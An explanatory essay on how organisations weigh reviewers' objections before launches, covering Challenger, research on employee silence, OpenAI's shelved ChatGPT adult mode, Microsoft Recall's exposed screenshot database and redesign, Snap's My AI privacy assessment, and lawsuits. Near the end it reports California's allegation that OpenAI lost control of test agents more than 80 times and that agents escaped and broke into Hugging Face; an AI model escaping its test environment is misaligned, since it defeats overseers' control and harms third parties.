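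The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching. Freezing weather was forecast, and the rubber rings in the booster joints seal more slowly when cold. The engineers wanted NASA to wait until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected on a conference call, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned, they recommended launching.

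Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, told the presidential commission on the accident that his side had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. In an ordinary review, the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe.

After years studying the records of the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she argued that they were applying NASA's usual engineering standard, which required numbers for any claim. The engineer Roger Boisjoly had seen blackened grease in a joint after a cold flight, a sign that hot gas had got past a seal. He wanted to delay the launch but couldn't turn this evidence into a probability of failure, so a standard meant to screen out weak arguments for flying worked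 against him.

His evidence was stronger than it looked that night. Seals had suffered damage on the coldest flight but also on a warm one, so temperature didn't seem to explain much. That comparison wrongly left out the flights without damage. When the commission counted every flight, it found damage on all the launches below 61°F and on only 4 of the 21 at 61°F or above. Thiokol's engineers might have made the same count with another day.

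Vaughan described the longer history behind the decision as the "normalization of deviance," in which people repeatedly depart from a rule or standard, no disaster follows, and the departure comes to seem safe. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings at all. When boosters came back with damaged seals, engineers studied the problem, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and approved the next flight through the proper procedures. Each safe return made the next approval easier. Some of the engineers who objected in January had themselves accepted the earlier damage.

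A software company could slip in the same way if it skipped a security test to meet one deadline and nothing went wrong. After 20 releases without the test or an incident, the test would look unnecessary, although the risk could still be as high as about 14% per release. No public evidence shows that Proton habitually skipped tests, so one exchange about a few days isn't enough to apply Vaughan's term here.

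An objector shouldn't normally have to prove that harm will happen, only that checking is worth the cost. Suppose there is a 5% chance that new code contains a serious hole, and a breach would cost $5 million. A test with an 80% chance of finding such a hole would delay the release by three days, at a cost of $60,000. On average the test saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $5 million, or $200,000, which is more than three times its cost. But it will find nothing 24 times out of 25, so a reviewer who is right to ask for it will usually seem to have wasted everyone's time. If the chance of a hole were only 0.5%, the test would save an average of $20,000, and the manager would be right to refuse it.

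### Why people keep quiet

Research on silence at work has found that employees fear for their reputations as well as their jobs. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was that others would see them in a bad light, for example as a troublemaker or complainer. Many also expected that speaking up would change nothing.

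Some of this happens even under a considerate boss. *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), by James Detert and Amy Edmondson, describes unspoken rules that employees bring to work, such as not embarrassing the boss in public and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. An engineer who follows that last rule takes on the burden of proof before any manager imposes it. Politer messages from Yen would probably have helped at Proton, but they wouldn't have brought out every doubt.

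The fear of speaking up can also be realistic. Ethan Burris's 2012 study *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it, and were less willing to adopt the challengers' ideas. This is the best evidence that objections are taken as a sign of a bad attitude even in companies without unusually harsh leaders.

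In the 1990s, Edmondson found that hospital nursing units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. Counting objections can be misleading for the same reason. If a launch review never produces a blocking finding, the products may be safe or the reviewers may have given up. None of these studies was about AI reviewers, and they rely heavily on what people chose to tell researchers, but their findings are consistent across quite different workplaces.

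### When a reviewer really is obstructing

Some reviewers do refuse by reflex, and a product team that complains about them may be right. Lee makes this case in *The Framework of No*. He is chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which sells security training, and has worked in security for nearly three decades. He writes about companies that stop their own staff from using AI tools, though reviewers can treat a product launch the same way.

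Lee describes security teams that ban whatever they can't easily secure and wait for certainty they never get. They form a committee that seldom meets, run a trial with three people for six months, or send the supplier a 47-page questionnaire. Each step sounds responsible and means nobody has to say no. By the time they reach an answer, the technology has changed and the review is out of date.

He thinks the underlying cause is often embarrassment. At a conference in March 2024, he asked about 300 security professionals to close their eyes and raise a hand if they were faking their knowledge of AI, and all but about ten did. He had just admitted to struggling himself, which must have encouraged them, so the poll wasn't rigorous. But the explanation is plausible, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a system can't say what would make it safe, and asking for more time is easier than admitting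 ignorance.

Users also lose something when a feature is delayed. Suppose the email assistant would save each of its million users two minutes a day. A 30-day delay would lose them a million hours and, at five leaks a week, prevent about 21 leaks. A reviewer who proposes the delay should be able to justify losing nearly 48,000 hours for each leak prevented. Slow releases can also weaken security, because a company that needs a week of checks before every release may take a week longer to fix a hole that attackers are already using.

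Along with the insults, Yen made a serious argument that people can't read all the code if AI writes most of it, and that requiring them to would stop releases altogether. He expected developers to specify tests that AI would write and run. But this is a better argument against reading every line than against a penetration test, because testers attack the running software and don't need to read its code. Their work should become more valuable as human code review declines.

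Lee's other main claim is that bans push people towards unapproved tools. He cites a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, which found that only 40% of companies had bought language model subscriptions, but workers at more than 90% used personal AI tools for their jobs. University of Melbourne researchers, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study of trust in AI. Almost half the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their company's policies, including putting sensitive information into public tools.

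These figures show that unapproved use is common, but not that bans cause it. A company without a subscription may have no ban, and people break permissive policies as well as strict ones. Lee also mentions the Samsung engineers who put confidential semiconductor code into ChatGPT in early 2023. Samsung had recently allowed them to use it and banned it only afterwards. Still, a ban that nearly everyone ignores protects very little and keeps the security team from seeing what people are doing. Lee wants companies to ask staff to show how they use AI, then secure that use.

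If every launch takes six months to approve, a product team's managers have a reason to avoid review by calling the next one an experiment, and the reviewer never hears about it.

### Telling the two apart

A reasoned objection usually states an attack, a condition for approval, an estimate of the costs and a date. For the email assistant, the difference might look like this:

| | Reflex refusal | Reasoned objection |
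|---|---|---|
| Attack | Language models aren't secure. | A stranger's email can make the assistant forward a bank statement. |
| Condition for approval | We need to be comfortable with it. | The assistant only drafts messages, or fewer than 1 in 1,000 test attacks succeed. |
| Costs | One breach could finish the company. | Release now means about 5 leaks a week; the tests mean a two-week delay. |
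| Date | Until further notice. | Results by the 14th, and a decision the next day. |

A product team can act on everything in the right-hand column. It can dispute the estimate, meet the condition or ask an executive whether two weeks is too long.

The request at Proton meets these standards fairly well. The employee named a test and how long it would take, and the implied condition was that the test found nothing serious. Cox's account includes no specific attack or estimate of costs, although the employee may have given them elsewhere. Managers should meet the same standards when they reject a reviewer's request. Yen could have named another check that would catch a serious hole without the delay, or said what Proton would lose by waiting a few days.

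A reviewer who can't describe an attack or propose a test may still be right. OpenAI's testers had little more than a feeling, and Boisjoly couldn't estimate the probability of failure. When an experienced person gives a vague warning, the company can set a deadline a few days away for making it specific. If the reviewer still can't describe an attack or propose a test by then, the product team has a fair case for going ahead.

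## Two launches that were stopped: ChatGPT's adult mode and Microsoft Recall

Companies sometimes stop a launch after people object. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT write erotica. In June 2024 Microsoft pulled Recall, a Windows feature that stores screenshots of the user's activity, five days before its planned release. It released a redesigned version ten months later. Neither company has said that its own launch review forced the decision.

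### Adult mode, from announcement to shelving

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside advisers on mental health. Within hours Altman announced adult mode, writing on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He hadn't warned his staff, and the post frustrated some of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the council's role is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. It adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council had no veto.

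Altman defended the plan as a matter of adults' freedom. He told critics, including the billionaire Mark Cuban, that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the treatment of R-rated films (Fortune, 2025). The Journal reported that he also expected erotica to increase growth and revenue. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes that he made the announcement amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT.

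The release slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI briefed the council in January, having already told its members that it planned to go ahead regardless of their concerns. All eight opposed the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to find ways to access the feature. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

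Employees had also worried that people would use the feature compulsively, ask for more and more extreme material, and withdraw from real relationships. OpenAI limited the plan to text, with no erotic images, voice or video, but that did little to address any of these worries.

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy, had also opposed the feature. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) relays the Journal's report that she doubted OpenAI could reliably block child-exploitation content or keep minors away from adult material. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised there. No public evidence shows whether her opposition played a part, so we can't infer from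 her dismissal how OpenAI treats people who object to a launch.

At the start of March, OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* quotes a spokesperson saying the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, but still intended to release the feature. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely and wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

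OpenAI does not appear to have revived adult mode since. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

### How many minors the age check would have missed

OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age. At one point in testing, the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so the software could have treated up to 12 million of them as adults.

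That figure measures access, not use or harm. Many of the 12 million would never have looked for erotica, some would have told ChatGPT their real age, and OpenAI might have improved the software before launch. The figure also leaves out minors who borrow an adult's account. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% of users, which may be a different measure because it could include adults mistaken for minors.

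OpenAI could have lowered the number by making the software more suspicious, but at a cost to adults. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in all, so about 800 million were adults. Suppose a stricter setting halved the number of minors missed, to 6 million, but wrongly flagged another 5% of adults. Then 40 million more adults would have to prove their age or do without the feature. (The 5% is invented.)

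OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both may be true, but the same error rate lets through more minors at a company with more users. At a 12% error rate, a website with 10,000 under-age visitors a week would let in 1,200 of them. Even if OpenAI had cut its error rate to 1%, a million minors a week could have got through.

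### Why OpenAI shelved it

News outlets have offered at least five explanations for why OpenAI stopped adult mode: advisers, staff, technical trouble, investors and a change of business focus. Most of their articles draw on the same two investigations, by the Journal and the Financial Times, so agreement among them adds little evidence.

The council's opposition can't have been enough by itself to stop the launch, because OpenAI kept working on adult mode for about two months after all eight members had opposed it. The employees' objections can't have been enough by themselves either, although some of them may have gained support over time. By March, staff were also asking what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity.

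Technical problems explain the delays better. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this selectively. The Next Web reports that when they used training data with sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. This partly bore out Beiermeister's worry about blocking prohibited content. But companies usually respond to a hard engineering problem by moving the date, as OpenAI did twice. To shelve the feature, someone also had to decide that it wasn't worth the extra work.

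Investors seem to have reached that conclusion. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* describes investors' criticism and internal resistance as the decisive factors, though its source is also the Financial Times.

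OpenAI's other decisions that week are the best evidence for a change of focus. It shut down Sora, its video app, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT, neither of which involved erotica. Axios reports that all signs pointed to OpenAI preparing to go public. Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios he would see the adult mode decision first as purely a business one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead pointed to public pressure over child safety and mental health, which had grown since October.

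These explanations fit together fairly well. The objections and technical trouble made adult mode look more expensive and more dangerous, while the turn towards business customers made it less valuable. A purely commercial explanation is less convincing because Altman had expected the feature to make money. If it had been safe and easy to build, OpenAI would have had less reason to drop it while trying to increase revenue.

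### What the council's opposition did

The council put a specific prediction on record before the planned launch. If OpenAI had released the feature and a vulnerable user had been harmed, the company couldn't have claimed that nobody had foreseen it. Having such a warning on record changes an executive's decision even when the executive disagrees with the prediction.

The council's opposition also became public when the Journal reported it, after the early March delay and before the shelving. Investors and employees with doubts could then point out that OpenAI's own chosen experts shared them. The timing suggests that the publicity helped stop the launch, but OpenAI might have dropped the feature anyway.

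OpenAI's stated reason was that it wanted research on emotional attachment, the council's main concern. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) adds that the company cited a lack of hard data on how such chats affect people. The council may have persuaded OpenAI, or the company may have decided for financial reasons and given a more respectable one. Notes from the meeting where executives made the decision would probably show which, but none are public.

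Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight founding members, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed only six. OpenAI hasn't explained the change, and people often leave advisory panels for ordinary reasons.

### How Recall exposed its own records

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, which would go on sale on 18 June. Recall regularly takes screenshots, and AI software on the computer analyses them so the user can search for almost anything they have seen. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) says that early internal testers liked using it to find a lost presentation or go back over an online course.

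Seventeen days before the Recall announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority.

Outside researchers soon got Recall running from a test version of Windows. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, found that Recall extracted the text from each picture and saved it in an ordinary database file. Microsoft had said that Recall's pictures were encrypted and never left the computer, but the encryption mainly protected a laptop stolen while switched off. Once the user logged in, Windows unlocked the disk, and malware running under that user's account could read the file.

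Malicious software could already steal passwords and documents, but Recall made the theft much easier. An attacker could copy a compact, searchable record of what the victim had already done, including messages the victim had since deleted, without waiting for the victim to open a private message or a bank account. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a free program called TotalRecall that collected the data automatically.

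*Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, an Ars Technica article from June 2024, reports that people could, without administrator access, read any user's Recall records on a shared computer, and that Recall did little or nothing to remove sensitive information from its screenshots or database.

On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would also have to prove they were present, through the company's Windows Hello sign-in system, before searching their history. Microsoft said it had also encrypted the search database. It still planned to release Recall on 18 June, but on 13 June it decided to offer the feature first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows. The new computers went on sale without Recall. Microsoft said it typically gathers feedback from Insider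 members before a wider release, so the original plan seems to have skipped a normal stage.

### The redesign and the release

In September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a much stronger design. It depends on an enclave, an area of memory that the computer keeps separate from the rest of Windows, so that even an administrator can't look inside. A search now works like this:

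1. The user asks to search and signs in through Windows Hello, normally with their face or fingerprint.
2. A security chip protects the encryption keys, which it ties to that user's identity. Only code inside the enclave can use them.
3. The enclave briefly decrypts the records and searches them.
4. It sends the results the user asked for, and nothing else, to the Recall window, which Microsoft treats as untrusted.
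5. The permission expires after a time. Limits on repeated requests slow down any program that tries to extract the whole history.

Recall encrypts each screenshot with its own key. A filter, on by default, is designed to keep out passwords, national identity numbers and credit card numbers. Users can also uninstall Recall.

The redesign fixes the worst problem, because an attacker can no longer copy a readable file. It can't remove all the risk, since Recall has to show users their own records. Malware that waits until the user signs in might still capture whatever appears on screen. Once Recall is set up, it also accepts a PIN as a fallback, so a partner who knows the PIN could probably search the user's history.

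Microsoft began testing Recall with Insiders in November 2024 and released it more widely on 25 April 2025, still calling it a preview. Assured, a security consultancy, notes that Recall is off by default on commercial devices. An employer has to allow it before employees can choose to turn it on.

In December 2024 Tom's Hardware tested a preview and found that, despite the filter, Recall still saved credit card and Social Security numbers in several situations. Making Recall opt-in also didn't protect people whose messages appear on somebody else's computer. In May 2025 Signal began blocking Recall from recording its Windows app by marking the app's windows as copyright-protected content, which Recall doesn't save.

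### What is known of Microsoft's internal review

Microsoft lists three assessments of Recall in its September post. Its own team of offensive security researchers spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in. An outside company, which Microsoft doesn't name, did a separate review and penetration test. Staff also completed a responsible AI assessment covering privacy, fairness and other risks.

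The post doesn't give dates for this work. Four months had passed since the announcement, so the "months" of internal testing could all have come after Beaumont and others found the flaw. Microsoft hasn't published the results or said what its formal review bodies decided before May.

Reviewers may have missed the database, or reported it and lost the argument. Or they may have approved it under ordinary Windows rules, which generally don't protect a user's files from other programs the user runs. Under those rules the database was an ordinary file, although it held far more private information than most. But those rules wouldn't explain how people could read another user's records, which Windows is supposed to prevent.

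A reviewer could have found Recall's main flaw in an afternoon by asking what a malicious program could read while the user was logged in. That is a standard threat-modelling question, and outsiders answered it within two weeks of the announcement.

### Why Microsoft moved faster

| | Adult mode | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Eight advisers, some employees and some investors | Outside security researchers |
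| Evidence | Measured age errors, prohibited content in tests, predictions about dependence | An attack that other people could repeat |
| Public or private | Private until leaks to newspapers | Public from the start |
| Time until the company stopped | About two months after the council's briefing | About two weeks after the first detailed findings |
| Main cost of stopping | A broken public promise and some lost revenue | New computers launched without a leading feature |
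| Result | No release date | Redesigned release after ten months |

Recall's critics had the stronger evidence. A Microsoft manager who doubted them could run TotalRecall and look at the output. OpenAI's advisers were predicting how people would feel after months of intimate conversations, which nobody could demonstrate in the same way. Errors in identifying users' ages were easier to measure, but people could still disagree about how many were acceptable.

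These two cases don't establish that a working demonstration is more persuasive than an expert's warning. Recall's critics also made their case in public, just after Microsoft had promised to put security first, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the evidence and how much from the embarrassment. A reviewer inside a company could have an equally good demonstration and still lose the dispute if only the product team sees it.

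The kind of problem also mattered. Microsoft could fix most of Recall's security flaws with better engineering, so it had a reason to pause and try again. OpenAI could reduce its errors in estimating users' ages, but if the council was right about emotional dependence, adult mode could harm users even when it worked as designed.

Both companies could also remove the feature without giving up the larger product. Microsoft still sold its computers, and ChatGPT kept running. Meta would have had a harder choice with Muse, because the product depended on the virtual machines that worried its engineers.

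### The harm nobody can count

Nobody can observe how much harm the launch of adult mode would have done, so we can't measure how much the people who objected prevented. OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies adult mode as a hazard rather than an incident and reasonably describes the risk as "averted or deferred".

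By a rough calculation, adult mode could have seriously harmed anywhere from 12 to 24,000 minors. The software might have treated 12 million minors as adults. The calculation assumes that between 1% and 20% of them would have used the feature, and that it would have seriously harmed between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of those users. Only the 12 million comes from reported figures. The other numbers are guesses, and someone could choose them to defend either the launch or the decision to shelve it.

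Even with a good estimate of the harm from adult mode, we wouldn't know how much harm OpenAI prevented by shelving it. The Next Web points out that smaller companies, which attract less scrutiny, already sell AI erotica. Some teenagers who would have used adult mode may have gone to one of those companies instead, where the age checks could be worse. In that case, OpenAI avoided blame for harm that happened anyway. Shelving the feature also meant a loss for adults who wanted it, which incident databases don't record.

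Recall is slightly easier to judge, because researchers demonstrated the attack. But the attack required malicious software on the victim's computer, or someone else with access to it. Many victims would have lost passwords and files even without Recall, so the redesign prevented only the additional loss. Had the original version shipped, Microsoft might also have fixed the database quickly after the first thefts. And if nobody attacks the redesigned version, we still won't know whether criminals would have attacked the original.

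Because of this uncertainty, a reviewer can claim that any cancelled feature would have been a disaster, and a product manager can claim that it would have been harmless. If a company rewards reviewers for the number of launches they stop, it will encourage them to stop safe ones.

Companies can check some of a reviewer's predictions without releasing the feature, and OpenAI now has a good opportunity to do so. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that in August OpenAI began using age prediction to move under-18s into a stricter version of ChatGPT, with no romantic language. OpenAI could ask a sample of users to verify their ages and count how many minors the software had missed. If the miss rate were still near 12%, the people who doubted the age check would have been right about it, regardless of what effects the erotica might have had. If the rate had fallen to a tiny fraction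 of 1%, the product team would have a better case for trying again to launch, though it would still have to answer the council's concern about dependence among adults.

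## What lawsuits and regulators add

OpenAI stopped adult mode and Microsoft stopped Recall by their own decision. Sometimes a regulator or a court takes part of that decision away from a company. Officials can require the company to assess a feature's risks before release, demand its internal records of a decision, and seek to hold individuals personally liable for what they signed or concealed. A reviewer without a veto can then at least point out that an outsider may one day read those records.

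### My AI's first four assessments

In February 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's models, to its messaging app Snapchat. Under UK data protection law, a company must write an impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. If the risk would remain high despite its planned protections, the company must also consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, before going ahead.

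The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives an unusually full account of how Snap reviewed and released its My AI chatbot. The company began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It discussed the risks in meetings from 22 to 24 February, dated its first assessment 24 February, and released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February. It opened the chatbot to every UK user on 19 April and met the ICO the next day.

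When the ICO asked to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The ICO made a formal demand on 19 May, and Snap handed over four versions, at first with parts blacked out. The third version is dated the day of the demand and the fourth is dated the day Snap first replied, so neither could have informed the decision to launch.

Releasing My AI to subscribers first limited the number of people exposed, but those early users were unusually young. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of its daily UK users in the subscriber-only period, compared with about 13% of its monthly users in April, when everyone got access.

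In October 2023 the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which alleged faults in every part of the assessment the law requires.

| Required part | Alleged fault in the first four versions | What Snap wrote in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| How the company will use the data | Unclear on advertising and on how long Snap keeps data | Each step, including what goes to OpenAI and Microsoft, with retention periods |
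| Whether that use is necessary and proportionate | Ignored how a chatbot differs from a search box | A comparison of what people tell each one |
| Risks to users | Left out advertising to teenagers, sensitive data, and users' poor understanding of the technology | Seven risks with reasons for each rating, and a separate analysis for teenagers |
| Protections | Nothing extra for teenagers; relied on policies it didn't explain | Age-based instructions to the chatbot, tools for parents, and the alternatives Snap had rejected |

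The most damaging entry, in all four versions, rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted". Taken literally, it meant that Snap had knowingly accepted a high risk to children and broken its duty to consult the regulator. Snap replied that its staff had settled on "medium", but someone had recorded the wrong rating and nobody had noticed the mistake in later versions. A senior executive gave the same account in a signed witness statement. The ICO accepted the explanation, but remarked that such an important error had survived four versions of a process Snap had called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

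As with severity ratings inside a company, one word decided what Snap had to do next.

### What the regulator made Snap redo

The ICO proposed ordering Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until Snap had written a new assessment and the ICO had approved it. In practice, that would have shut down the chatbot in the UK, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users. Finextra's headline, *ICO issues enforcement notice to Snap Inc over AI chatbot failings*, is misleading because the notice was only a warning of a possible order and its findings were provisional.

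Snap delivered its fifth assessment on 22 November. The ICO found that the assessment complied and closed the case in May 2024 without issuing an order. My AI stayed available throughout, so everyone in the UK could use it for seven months before Snap had an assessment that satisfied the regulator.

The investigation also led to some product changes. In its early assessments, Snap had counted the warning people saw when they first opened My AI as a safeguard against sharing confidential information. Snap later moved that warning to a support page without explaining why. In December 2023 it revised the opening notice, and by February 2024 parents could turn off My AI on a teenager's account.

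The ICO judged whether Snap had assessed the risks properly, not whether its conclusions were right. For instance, Snap had decided that people would be more guarded with My AI than with a search engine, and the ICO made no finding on whether that was true. A company can therefore meet its duty to assess risks and still release a feature that its own privacy reviewer considers too dangerous.

The ICO did not make a final ruling that Snap had broken the law before launch, though it called the earlier risk analysis "cursory". A commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Insights from the ICO’s Snap decision on GenAI enforcement*, goes further and describes the first four versions of the assessment as failures. The ICO's closing statement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), told the industry to deal with these risks before bringing products to market. A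 product manager could draw a different lesson, since Snap launched first, rewrote its assessment nine months later and faced no enforcement action.

Nothing public shows whether a reviewer at Snap had objected, but privacy reviewers at other companies can use the case. When the law requires an analysis of the risk to teenagers, a reviewer who needs two weeks for it no longer has to ask the product team for a favour. The reviewer can say that the company may not launch until the analysis exists, and can use the case to show what a regulator considered not thorough enough.

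### What the EU's AI Act requires before release

The EU's data protection law contains the same duty to assess high-risk uses of personal data. The EU's AI Act adds more duties, but many of the ones that require an assessment before release don't apply yet. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them and assess the large-scale risks they pose. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to show before release that they meet the Act's requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An ordinary email assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so its reviewer would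 have to rely on data protection law.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The case concerns how the company tested its models rather than whether it should have released a feature. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the company broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. He also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

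Accusing staff of ignoring the signs is very different from accusing them of missing the signs. If staff ignored them, someone saw the signs and decided to carry on, and there may be a record of the argument. No argument could have started if the monitoring was too weak for anyone to notice the signs. Two employees emailed executives to ask for better monitoring. Their emails may help show what the company knew about that weakness, but they don't show that anyone saw the agents escape.

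Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have considered many of the incidents too minor to publish, so the gap doesn't prove concealment. Bonta also complains that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that's accurate, the state has seen little of what employees wrote to each other.

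OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs may have the same problem, but most of the steps he listed came after the break-in, and the complaint is largely about what OpenAI did before it.

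Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person who received a misleading statement, as California courts have done in other cases. Even so, a court order on how OpenAI monitors its tests would probably affect future disputes more than the penalties.

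Part of the case rests on what OpenAI promised. A reviewer who wants more monitoring could tell executives that the company has publicly said it already does this, and that a state may sue if it doesn't. The company's lawyers might then make future promises vaguer.

California Attorney General Bonta had more leverage in October 2025, when OpenAI was trying to restructure. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had obtained concessions to ensure that safety would come first. The concessions, which included the safety committee's veto, did not require a trial.

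Florida went further on personal liability in June 2026 by suing Altman as well as OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). If the suit succeeded, chief executives would have a personal reason to read a reviewer's memo before overruling it.

### When the security chief is the defendant

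The two best-known recent US cases about a security chief's personal legal responsibility did not involve AI features. In the first, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Hackers had broken into the company's Orion product, and the SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had misled investors about its security. CPO Magazine's *SEC Civil Actions Against SolarWinds and Its CISO Dismissed With Prejudice* describes it as the first US case to charge a security chief personally with fraud of this kind. The SEC wanted Brown to pay penalties and be barred from serving as an officer or director of other public companies.

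The SEC's complaint relied partly on presentations in which Brown had warned colleagues that the company's critical systems were very vulnerable. Giving such warnings is part of a security chief's job, but the SEC used them to argue that he knew the company's public claims were false. Other security chiefs could conclude that they should write fewer warnings, or that they should correct their companies' public claims.

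In July 2024 a judge dismissed many of the allegations because they relied on hindsight and speculation, according to Particle News' *SEC Drops SolarWinds Case Over Sunburst Disclosures*. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest and agreed never to bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond "the exercise of its discretion". No court found that Brown had misled anyone, and he kept his job, but he was a defendant for two years.

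### Attaullah Baig's suit against Meta

In the other case, the security chief sued. Attaullah Baig says he was head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and that Meta fired him in February 2025 for raising security and privacy problems. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports his claim that the firing came less than two months after he told Zuckerberg he had gone to the SEC. He says Meta used "poor performance" as a pretext. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* adds that he alleges two years of escalating retaliation, including lower performance ratings.

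Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit in March 2026 but left him free to try again. She found that he hadn't alleged enough facts to show that he had reported such fraud or breaches (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026).

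By late October Baig had filed a fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the court to dismiss it permanently. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argues he still hasn't shown that the managers who allegedly retaliated against him knew about his protected reports. No court has decided whether he was right about WhatsApp's security or why Meta fired him.

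A reviewer can therefore be right about a flaw and have no protection under this law. A reviewer who writes that "a stranger can read users' mail" has described a security problem. To be protected, the reviewer would also have to report something like fraud, for example that the company is telling investors the mail is safe. The managers who punish the reviewer must also have known about the report, and a dated email to them is better evidence of that than anyone's memory of a meeting.

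### Whether liability keeps objections out of writing

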